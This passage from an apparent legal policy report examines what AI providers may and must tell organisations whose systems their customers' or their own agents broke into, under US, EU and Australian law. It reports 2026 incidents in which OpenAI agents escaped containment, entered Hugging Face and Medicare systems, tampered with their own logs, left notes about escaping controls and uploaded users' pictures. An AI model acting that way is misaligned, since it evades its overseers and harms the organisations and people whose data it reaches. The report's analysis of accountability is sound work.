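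A known victim may object to the provider telling the victim's government, perhaps because it fears a regulator. If nobody else is in danger, the provider can leave out the victim's name and send the CERT only the intruder's network addresses and methods. It can't do this where the law requires a full report, or where the victim has hundreds of customers who need to know.

A provider should leave out the CERT if its government could use the notice against the victim. Some CERTs belong to a security ministry, and the intruder may work for the same government. If an attacker has used a model to read an exiled newspaper's email, a report to the home country's CERT could reveal to the state which journalists to look for and that somebody has noticed the operation. When in doubt, the provider should write only to the victim, because it can still tell the CERT later but can't take the information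 back. The first message shouldn't go through the mailbox that the intruder has been reading or list sources or documents. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a security helpline for journalists and activists that can help the victim check the message.

Most victims in a rival country are ordinary organisations, and a provider should notify a hospital in Chengdu as it would one in Leeds, subject to any sanctions. But officials at a ministry or army may think an apology from an American AI company is a cover story for an American spy agency. The notice should say plainly that a commercial model acted without instructions, if the log supports that, and give the address and times so that the victim can check. The provider should tell its own government first, but shouldn't let it block the notice indefinitely, since a government may prefer to leave a rival's weakness unfixed. If officials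 ask for a delay, the provider should get the request in writing, with an end date.

Compromises of secret systems need the most care because the log itself may contain secrets. An agent that got into a defence contractor's network could have copied a classified document into a transcript that dozens of employees can open. The provider should restrict access to the log, delete nothing, and phone its national agency, saying only that it has found possible access to a sensitive government system and needs a secure way to send details. If the system belongs to an ally, the agency can tell its counterpart there. The provider should still ask the agency to confirm that the owner knows, because agency staff may assume someone else has notified the owner.

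## What the law lets a company or researcher tell a victim

A provider that knows whom to notify must still work out what it may lawfully tell them, because a useful warning can break the law or a promise to customers. The provider's evidence usually comes from a customer's private conversation with a model, which may contain other people's personal data. Police may also be investigating and not want the intruder to find out.

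Suppose an American AI provider finds that a customer used its model to copy 4,000 files from Northfield Hospital, a fictional private hospital in Ohio. The provider's account records include the customer's email address, payment card, network addresses and login times. The conversation contains the customer's instructions, the model's replies and whatever the hospital's server sent back, including patients' records and an administrator's password.

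American rules on private communications restrict a provider much less when its own agent was the intruder. An internal test has no customer whose messages need protecting, so those rules probably didn't stop OpenAI from sending Services Australia the full log of the Medicare intrusion.

### Conversations and account records in the United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that carry or store electronic messages for the public. Under section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a company covered by the Act may not knowingly disclose the contents of a communication to anyone unless an exception applies, but it may give records about the customer to "any person other than a governmental entity" (full text on FindLaw). The provider can therefore give Northfield the customer's network address and login times, but it can't volunteer them to the police or to CISA without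 an exception.

Governmental entities are defined as American federal, state and local bodies. If a county owned Northfield, the hospital would be a governmental entity, and the provider would need an exception to give it the same records. The definition excludes foreign governments, so the provider may send a foreign government's CERT records that it couldn't volunteer to CISA.

Section 2702 restricts only disclosure, so the provider's own staff may read the conversation. It is less clear how much of a notice counts as contents. The law defines contents as any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so even a paraphrase can count. The provider knows that someone copied 4,000 files only because it read the conversation, so on a strict reading that fact is contents too. On a looser reading, the notice describes an event on the hospital's own network without disclosing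 anyone's message. The looser reading is more sensible, but no court appears to have decided whether it applies to a warning like this one.

If the strict reading is right, the provider needs one of the exceptions for contents. The table lists those that might apply.

| Exception | Who may receive the contents | How well it fits Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| The provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Governmental entities only | It fits if the intruder could disable clinical systems. It is doubtful if he only copied files. |
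| The provider obtained the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime | Law enforcement only | Contested, because misuse monitoring looks for such contents on purpose |
| Disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property | Anyone | Weak, because the warning mainly protects the hospital |
| The sender, the recipient or, for some services, the subscriber consents | Anyone | Possible, if the customer consented by accepting the provider's terms |
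| The disclosure is to the intended recipient | The recipient | Untested. The hospital's server received the agent's commands, but the stored conversation is between the customer and the provider. |

The emergency exception doesn't let the provider send the conversation to a private hospital, even if patients might die. The provider would have to give it to the police or CISA and ask them to warn the hospital. A county hospital, as a government entity, could receive it directly. The crime exception covers contents but not customer records, so a provider relying on it could give the police an incriminating conversation but not the name on the account. The police would need legal process to get the name. These exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it, and Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose rewriting the law to make that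 explicit.

A customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure for at least $1,000 in damages. Lecture slides from Stanford list good-faith reliance on a warrant or court order as a defence, but a provider that volunteers a warning has no order to rely on. An attacker is unlikely to sue, since he would have to admit that the account was his. A legitimate security tester whom the provider mistakenly reported to the police would be more likely to sue. The legal risk of a short warning to the right hospital is probably small compared with the harm of staying silent.

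### Does the Act cover chatbots?

All of this assumes that the Act applies to conversations with an AI model. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) concludes that it probably does, because a chatbot service transmits and stores messages, but finds no reported decision that directly addresses the question.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, gives the fullest argument that the Act covers hosted AI models. Courts have accepted for over 20 years that traffic between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents. Prompts are much like search queries, and she argues that the model's replies are contents too. She also points to a warrant application in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Act to get a user's data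 from OpenAI, but concedes he may have copied the wording from a template.

In 2024, however, the California Court of Appeal held that the Stored Communications Act didn't restrict what Snap and Meta, the companies behind Snapchat and Facebook, could disclose. Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial for his brother's murder, had subpoenaed both companies. One part of the Act protects material that a company holds "solely" to provide storage or processing, and the court reasoned that Snap and Meta also access and use their customers' data for their own business purposes.

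Pell and Salgado (2024) argued in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the decision upset a decades-old understanding of the law. The case went to the California Supreme Court, where the Wikimedia Foundation and others urged the judges to reject the ruling, according to Yamada in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*.

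Because AI companies scan conversations for misuse, and many train models on them, a court that followed the appeal court's reasoning would probably place these companies outside the Act. A provider could then send Northfield anything its own terms allowed, but it could also give any user's conversations to anyone who asked. Being able to warn victims more easily is therefore not enough reason for a provider to welcome the ruling.

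A log that a company keeps for safety reviews may also fall outside the U.S. Code's definition of "electronic storage," which covers temporary storage during transmission and storage for backup. That would affect only the rule for services that transmit messages, since the rule for storage services doesn't use the term.

A panel at a 2026 privacy conference also thought the Act covers many chatbots, according to a Perkins Coie summary. Until a court rules, a provider should plan its notices as if the Act applied.

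### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA, removes most of this difficulty while it is in force. It allows private companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the federal government notwithstanding any other provision of law, so it overrides the Stored Communications Act. Indicators include the method of an attack and the harm it caused, with a description of the stolen information. A notice giving Northfield the time, the method and a description of the copied files fits the definition closely.

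According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, companies that share information under the act are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and the public can't use freedom of information laws to obtain what they send the government. DHS and DOJ (2024) note in official guidance that the permission to share applies even where the protection from lawsuits doesn't, for example when a company reports directly to the FBI instead of using the channel that Homeland Security runs.

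Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In the Northfield case, the provider would remove the patients' names and keep the intruder's network address. CDT, a digital rights group, has criticised this test as too loose, because a company may share a customer's details unless it actually knows they are irrelevant. It also objected that the official guidance leaves the main communications privacy laws off its list of laws to watch. The criticism is fair, and a provider can avoid the problem by checking whether each personal detail is relevant before sharing it.

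The act doesn't permit a provider to send a whole conversation just because part of it describes an attack. It also excludes foreign governments, including their national CERTs and state hospitals. It doesn't specifically address AI either. That probably doesn't matter for Northfield, since the intruder attacked an ordinary server, but it might matter in a case such as the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

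The larger problem is that the act keeps expiring. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and on 12 November Congress restored it through 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry from the end of September to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

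*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the House version of the annual defence bill included a ten-year renewal of the law, but the Senate version didn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to restrict the agency CISA, whose past practices he considers a threat to free speech. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that there was still no long-term renewal as of 23 November.

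A lapse may change little for companies that already share information. The security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information sharing centre, thought the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on its members, according to Paubox. But its members already know one another, while a provider writing to an unfamiliar hospital has only the law to rely on. During a lapse, the provider could still give customer records to a private hospital. It could also tell the government about general patterns, because the Justice Department took the view in a 2014 white paper that companies may share aggregated data if it excludes the contents of communications and reveals nothing about a particular customer (Hadley 2014, *Scope of Stored Communications Act Continues to Be Defined*).

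### Warning others under the GDPR

In the European Union, the GDPR governs information about identifiable living people. This includes an intruder's name and email address, patients' records and often a network address, which the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 can be personal data. The GDPR does not cover the fact that someone entered a hospital's records server at 14:05. An American provider has to follow the GDPR when it offers its service to people in the EU.

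A company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, including passing it on. The usual ground for a warning is legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It applies if the company or someone else has a genuine interest in the use, the use is necessary for that interest, and the interests or rights of the person the data is about don't outweigh it.

Recital 49, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, recognises processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate" for network security as a legitimate interest. Recitals don't bind courts, but they guide interpretation. This one mentions public authorities, CERTs, communications providers and suppliers of security technology, and an AI company may not be any of these. That shouldn't matter much, because Article 6 also covers the interests of third parties, and the hospital has an interest in removing an intruder.

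If Northfield were in Ireland, the provider could give it the intruder's network address, because staff need it to search their logs and an intruder's wish to stay hidden carries little weight. The hospital doesn't need his name or payment details to secure its server, so the provider should give those only to the police. Recital 50 of the GDPR supports reporting a possible crime to the authorities. Article 10 restricts how private companies use data about criminal offences, and it is disputed how far that covers mere suspicion. This is another reason not to name the customer to the hospital.

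The patients' records need more care because they are health data, for which legitimate interest alone isn't a sufficient legal basis. The provider should send a list of file names instead of the files, and send it securely because the names alone may identify patients. It should also limit which of its staff can open the records.

The GDPR also gives people the right to know who has received their data. An intruder could ask the provider whether it had sent his network address to a hospital. The provider may be able to refuse, for instance under national rules that protect investigations. It should still record why it sent each item, in case a regulator asks.

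### Privacy terms and contracts

Providers' own terms can widen or narrow what they may tell a victim. Consumer privacy policies commonly reserve the right to disclose data to prevent crime or protect other people. This helps a provider argue that the customer consented to the warning, although a court might not accept a sentence in a long policy as consent. Contracts with business customers are often stricter. The provider may have agreed to process data only on the customer's instructions, and a customer who is committing the crime won't instruct it to notify the victim. A provider can avoid this by including an exception for victim notification in the contract.

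OpenAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, is to disclose user content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". The policy covers police requests, not warnings the company sends on its own initiative, but a customer who has read it may feel misled on learning that OpenAI volunteered a conversation to someone else. A provider could prevent this by stating plainly in its terms that if it finds someone has used an account to break into a system, it will tell the victim what happened and when, and will give the police the conversation only when the law allows.

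### Police requests and secrecy orders

A provider can usually refuse a police officer's request to delay warning a victim. Agreeing can make sense if police are about to copy the intruder's server or suspect a member of the hospital's staff, because a warning could lead the culprit to destroy evidence. These reasons rarely justify a delay of more than a few days. The provider should get the request in writing and refuse it if the intruder could harm patients in the meantime. It can also ask whether police object to a narrower warning, such as a call to one named executive asking the hospital to change an administrator's password.

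When American police obtain a customer's data, a judge can forbid the provider to tell anyone that the warrant or subpoena exists, if disclosure might endanger someone or seriously damage the investigation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek* (2026) describes how such orders kept a 2018 demand to Apple for data on two members of Congress secret until 2021.

An order that forbids a provider to disclose a warrant doesn't ordinarily stop it from reporting an intrusion it discovered itself. But a notice that arrives the day after the warrant may still reveal the investigation. The provider's lawyers should read the order's exact words and, if they are unclear, ask the prosecutor or the judge whether the notice may go out.

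Secrecy orders do the most harm when the account under investigation belongs to another victim. If an intruder had taken over a developer's account, police might serve a warrant for its contents, and a secrecy order would stop the provider from telling the developer. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) proposes letting cloud customers appoint an independent third party to act for them when an order keeps them uninformed. The proposal is meant to protect customers' legal rights, such as the confidentiality of their conversations with lawyers, but the third party could also ask the judge to allow a warning that the account had been stolen.

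### What the provider may tell Northfield

The table applies these rules to the hospital in Ohio, with an Irish version for the GDPR.

| | The hospital | The national CERT | The police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act (contested whether it covers chatbots) | Account records: yes. Conversation: only under an exception, and it is contested whether a bare warning counts as contents. | For CISA, records and conversation only under an exception, such as an emergency | As for CISA, plus a conversation obtained inadvertently (contested for misuse monitoring) |
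| 2015 act, while in force | Time, method, network address and a description of the stolen files: yes | CISA: yes. A foreign CERT: no. | Federal police: yes, though without full protection from lawsuits if the company contacts them directly |
| GDPR, for an Irish hospital | Time, system, network address and file names: yes. Customer's name: probably not. | The same, if the CERT needs it to help | Yes, including the customer's name |
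| American secrecy order | The intrusion: usually yes. The warrant: no. | The same | The police who obtained the order already know |

While the 2015 act is in force, the provider can phone the hospital on the first day and give it the time, the server, the network address, the method and a description of the files. It can send CISA the same information without patients' names. If the act has lapsed, the safest way to start is with a question, such as "Did you authorise anyone to test your records server on 3 March, between 14:00 and 15:00?" A question discloses less than an accusation, and the answer would show whether the hospital had hired a tester. It still reveals that something happened, which carries some legal risk on the strictest reading of the Stored Communications Act, but the provider should accept that risk.

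The provider can wait to disclose the full conversation but should preserve it and suggest that the hospital report the crime. Police can then get a warrant for the conversation and the customer's identity, which resolves the Stored Communications Act problem and gives the provider a court order to rely on. The next section covers the reports that the law requires of the hospital or the provider.

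### Outside researchers

The Stored Communications Act applies to services that carry or store messages for the public, so it doesn't usually restrict a researcher who finds an intruder's files. OALABS, for example, got the logs from the owner of the hijacked server and was not the attacker's provider. Researchers face more legal risk when they check what they have found.

A researcher who has a list of victims and their stolen passwords can't directly check which passwords still work without logging in. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, with no exception for good intentions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. A login page is such a gate, and a stolen password doesn't give a researcher permission to pass through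 it. Reading a page that anyone can open carries much less legal risk.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work to test, investigate or correct a flaw in a way that avoids harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a private lawsuit, and the department can withdraw it. It also may not cover a researcher who tries a stolen password to check whether the victim has changed it, because that isn't clearly testing for a flaw.

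The risk is greater in some other countries. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a company's software, used it to open a database with data on about 700,000 shoppers, and reported the problem. Someone who used a password obtained from a criminal to check on the victim of a break-in would have even less of an excuse.

Many organisations publish a safe-harbour policy, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. An organisation can give permission only for its own systems, so if a contractor runs Northfield's server, Northfield's promise doesn't bind the contractor. These policies also commonly forbid researchers to use other people's passwords or copy personal data. AI companies' safe harbours cover tests of their own models and services but don't permit researchers to enter victims' systems.

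Holding the stolen files also carries legal risk. A researcher in the EU who keeps patients' records has duties under the GDPR. In the United States, the main federal offence of possessing stolen passwords requires an intent to defraud, so an honest researcher has a good defence. Asking the victim for a fee would weaken that defence and could look like extortion. A researcher should open only as many files as it takes to identify the owner, store them encrypted and offline, and ask the victim or the police before deleting them, since the files may be evidence.

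A researcher could email Northfield the name and date of one file, explain where the files turned up, and state that the researcher has not tried to log in and wants no payment. The hospital can then check for itself whether the password still works.

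## When the law requires a report, and to whom

The law often permits a provider to warn a victim, within the limits described in the last section, but rarely requires it to. Two groups of laws come close to doing so. Breach notification laws apply to the breached organisation, while newer laws on advanced AI apply to developers but require them to report to governments.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Must an AI provider warn the organisation its model attacked? |
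|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", mainly death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk. | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Nearly the same as SB 53 | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services. 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. | No |
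| EU AI Act, enforceable against these providers since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office. 2 to 15 days under the code of practice. | No |
| GDPR | The organisation that controls the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, to the data protection authority. The people affected must hear too if the risk is high. | Only if the provider was processing data for that organisation |
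| NIS2, through EU countries' own laws | Larger organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An incident that significantly affects their services | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month, to the CERT or regulator | No |
| CIRCIA (US), once CISA's final rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure organisations | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment, to CISA | No |
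| Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme | Federal agencies and most organisations with turnover above A$3 million | A breach likely to cause someone serious harm | As soon as practicable, to the privacy regulator and the people affected | No |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under its reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, a report must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to name anyone the model attacked.

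A victim is also unlikely to learn anything from the state. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or state agencies, but victims aren't on that list. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary. An organisation that already knows about an attack can file its own report, since the reporting channel is open to the public.

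Most intrusions fall below the law's threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill includes three kinds of critical safety incident that involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". CalMatters (2025) gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. An AI agent could copy the records of every patient in a hundred hospitals without meeting any of these tests, provided nobody was hurt and the losses stayed under $1 billion.

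A fourth kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This comes closer to the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI's models sometimes tried to tamper with their own logs. But it excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception, and "materially" is open to interpretation. The state concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's broader 2024 bill. That bill would not have required notice to Hugging Face either, because reports would have gone to the Attorney General, within 72 hours.

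New York finalized its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports it requires contain the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue, so a victim couldn't enforce it.

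California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, but Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes that period as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which may be later. A company that spends a month establishing what its agent did could argue that the 72 hours had not yet started. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

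In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would have developers monitor these models for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". Because it requires both, the proposal is narrower than OpenAI's own rule for sending notices, under which bypassing the controls is enough. The proposal would close the largest gap in the law, but the reports would presumably still go to the state.

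### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights such as data protection, so an agent's copying of patients' records might qualify even if nobody was hurt.

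The deadlines are in the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories promise a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They should also record the harm and "the victim or affected group". A provider that follows the code may therefore have to describe the victim to the AI Office, but it can do so without contacting the victim. One more line in the code, asking signatories whether and when they told the victim, would make that omission visible.

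It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents of 2026. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the July intrusions happened in tests. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent that broke into Hugging Face was acting in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to get out. The exclusion doesn't affect other EU laws, so the GDPR still applies to tests.

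### What breach laws require of the victim

Breach laws matter to a provider mainly because its notice can start the victim's reporting deadline. Suppose a provider phones the fictional Northfield Hospital, in Ireland, at 9 am on Monday to say that an intruder has copied 4,000 files. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the hospital has 72 hours from becoming "aware" of a breach to report it to the Irish regulator. European regulators' guidance gives an organisation a short time to check an outsider's tip before it counts as aware. If the hospital finds a login that confirms the tip at 3 pm that day, its deadline is 3 pm on Thursday. It can report what it knows by then and add the rest later.

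The hospital must also tell the patients without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, as stolen medical records would. A provider that holds the only list of copied files controls how soon the hospital can do this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. These changes would reduce the hospital's paperwork but wouldn't require anyone to tell the hospital about a breach.

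The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data on another organisation's behalf to tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay. This duty applies to a supplier such as Salesloft in the Drift case, and to an AI provider if someone breaks into a business customer's account and reads personal data stored there. The provider has no such duty to Northfield, because Northfield never gave it any data to process.

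NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, requires an organisation in a listed sector to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The organisation must also inform its own customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to disrupt the service they get. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late, so details vary. Even an AI provider that falls into a listed sector only has to report incidents that affect its own services, so it may not have to report an agent that quietly copies someone else's files, because that doesn't interrupt the provider's service.

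The American equivalent, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), requires an organisation that "experiences" a covered incident to report it to CISA within 72 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and then aimed for May 2026, so a company should check whether the rule is in force before relying on reports under it. The duty excludes most provider cases because the provider only knows about a break-in that the hospital experienced.

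In Australia, an organisation that suspects a breach has 30 days to assess it. It must then tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. The scheme covers only personal information. According to OpenAI, its agent reached no individuals' records in the Medicare portal. If that is correct, even Services Australia, the victim, did not have to notify anyone under this law.

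### When the provider's own agent is the intruder

The law is slightly stricter when the provider's own agent does the damage, but even then no law in the table clearly requires the provider to notify the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

The breach laws assign their duties to whoever held the data at the time of the intrusion. At Northfield, that is the hospital, whether the intruder was a criminal or an AI agent in a failed test. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count loss of control as an incident only if someone is hurt or the model's deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AI Act's reporting duty does not depend on who gave the model its instructions, and it is subject to the research exclusion.

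The GDPR may still oblige the provider to tell the patients. If the agent copied their records into a log that the provider keeps, the provider now holds personal data and decides what to do with it, which probably makes it responsible for that copy. Article 14 requires an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to inform that person within a month and say where the data came from. To comply, the provider would have to tell 4,000 patients that it got their records from Northfield, and it could hardly do that without calling the hospital first. The article has an exception for disproportionate effort, and an American provider could also argue that an internal test has nothing to do with the services it offers Europeans. The case for a duty is untested, but a provider's lawyers should consider it before they conclude that none exists.

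The duty is much clearer when the agent exposes the provider's own users. OpenAI's agents uploaded users' pictures to image-hosting sites in 53 cases. OpenAI already held those pictures, so ordinary breach rules could apply to it directly. If a picture identified a person in the EU, the duty to report would depend on whether an unlisted link put that person at risk.

Apart from statutes, American courts generally expect someone whose conduct has created a danger, even innocently, to take reasonable care to limit it, which may include giving a warning. This duty could apply to a provider whose agent broke in but not to one whose customer did. The rule is usually stated in terms of physical harm, so it would help Northfield much more if the agent had disabled its medicine pumps than if the agent had copied its files.

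### Investigations and lawsuits after the 2026 incidents

Governments began investigating under existing powers within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The request covered notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Such letters help victims as well as prosecutors, because a victim without its own logs depends on the provider's.

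California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on 1 October that he had served the company with an investigative subpoena (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, neither of which is a reporting law. The suit alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

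Two allegations in California's complaint against OpenAI bear directly on notification. The first is that OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. If so, the victim notified the provider. The second is that OpenAI has not given the state "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations. But if the second is right, a state with subpoena power couldn't get a list that OpenAI needs to notify victims. The complaint asks for an injunction, and a judge who granted one could in principle order OpenAI to finish notifying the organisations on that list.

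The European Commission faces the same shortage of facts. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had hit any organisations in the EU. Without that information, the Commission can't warn the victims itself.

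The Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or delay them to January. On 6 December it was still saying publicly that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers questioned that reading in October because of the exclusion for research and testing. A decision that settles this will probably determine whether the five-day deadline for reporting cyber attacks covers the kind of incident that has caused the most trouble so far.

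Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the Australian Signals Directorate was still investigating the Medicare intrusion on 24 September. Whether OpenAI broke Australian law is a separate and difficult question. The federal Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it, so a court would have to decide whether a model's conduct can satisfy the intent requirement. Data is restricted only if an access control system protects it, so the finding that the portal let guests in without an account could matter a great deal in court, though it mattered little for the notice. Neither point affects whether OpenAI's delay in giving notice was lawful, because a delay is unlawful only if the law sets a deadline.

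### Should the law require providers to notify victims?

The strongest reason for a duty to warn victims is that nobody else may be able to warn them. Services Australia might never have found the intrusion on its own, and the states and the Commission have had trouble getting even a list of incidents. Even if a government received every report, it would still have to pass each one on to the victim, and a report to California is confidential by default.

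Letting providers decide whether to notify victims also rewards those that stay silent. OpenAI made a series of public apologies and faced considerable litigation partly because it searched its records and told people what it found. A competitor that never searched would have faced less of both. A legal duty to notify would apply to both companies. It could also remove the uncertainty under the Stored Communications Act, if legislators explicitly permitted providers to send the notice.

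One precedent for requiring an outsider to give a warning is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means breaching the patient's confidentiality. A provider that has read a customer's conversation about an attack on Northfield is in a similar position, although a stolen file does not threaten anyone's life.

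A 72-hour deadline would also have brought the Medicare notice forward by 26 days, if it had run from the date by which OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. It would not have shortened the weeks before that date, when OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusion.

The most serious objection to a duty that begins with discovery is that it discourages developers from looking. OpenAI already pays heavily to search its old records, and each case it finds would bring a deadline and the risk of a fine. The cheapest way to comply would be to stop searching. A legislature would therefore have to require developers to monitor and keep logs as well as send notices. OpenAI's proposal for California includes monitoring, which suggests that developers could accept it.

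Fines can also produce too many notices. Suppose a missed notice costs a provider $1 million, the maximum fine per violation under SB 53, and an unnecessary one costs $1,000 in staff time. The provider saves money by sending a notice whenever the chance that the intrusion was real exceeds 0.1% (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000). At that threshold, a thousand organisations could get a notice for each one that an agent had really entered, and they would soon learn to ignore AI companies. Fines should apply to cases that a person has confirmed from the log, not to an AI reviewer's first flag.

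A notice can become evidence against the company that sends it, as the redacted communications in California's case may. Lawyers who expect this will make notices shorter and vaguer, or send them later. CIRCIA offers a model because it keeps the reports themselves out of court but lets the underlying facts be proved by other means. Under a similar rule for notices, a victim who sued the provider couldn't use the notice as evidence but would at least know that it had been attacked.

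The privacy objection applies mostly to misuse by customers, where a duty to warn every target would give providers reason to read more conversations and treat more security testers as criminals. The objection doesn't apply when the provider's own agent was the intruder, and the case for a duty is much stronger there because the provider created the danger. A law could start by covering only that situation. It could require the provider to notify both the victim and the state within 72 hours after a person confirms that the agent got in and knows whose system it was.

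Such a law could allow the first notice to be incomplete, as NIS2 does with staged reporting and SB 53 does by letting developers amend their reports. It would also need exceptions for when notice is dangerous or forbidden, such as when a hostile government reads the victim's mailbox or a secrecy order applies. The Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026), argues that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state could add the question "Have you told the victim?" to its form with almost no extra work, and officials could follow up when the answer was no.

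## What providers' threat reports say about notifying victims

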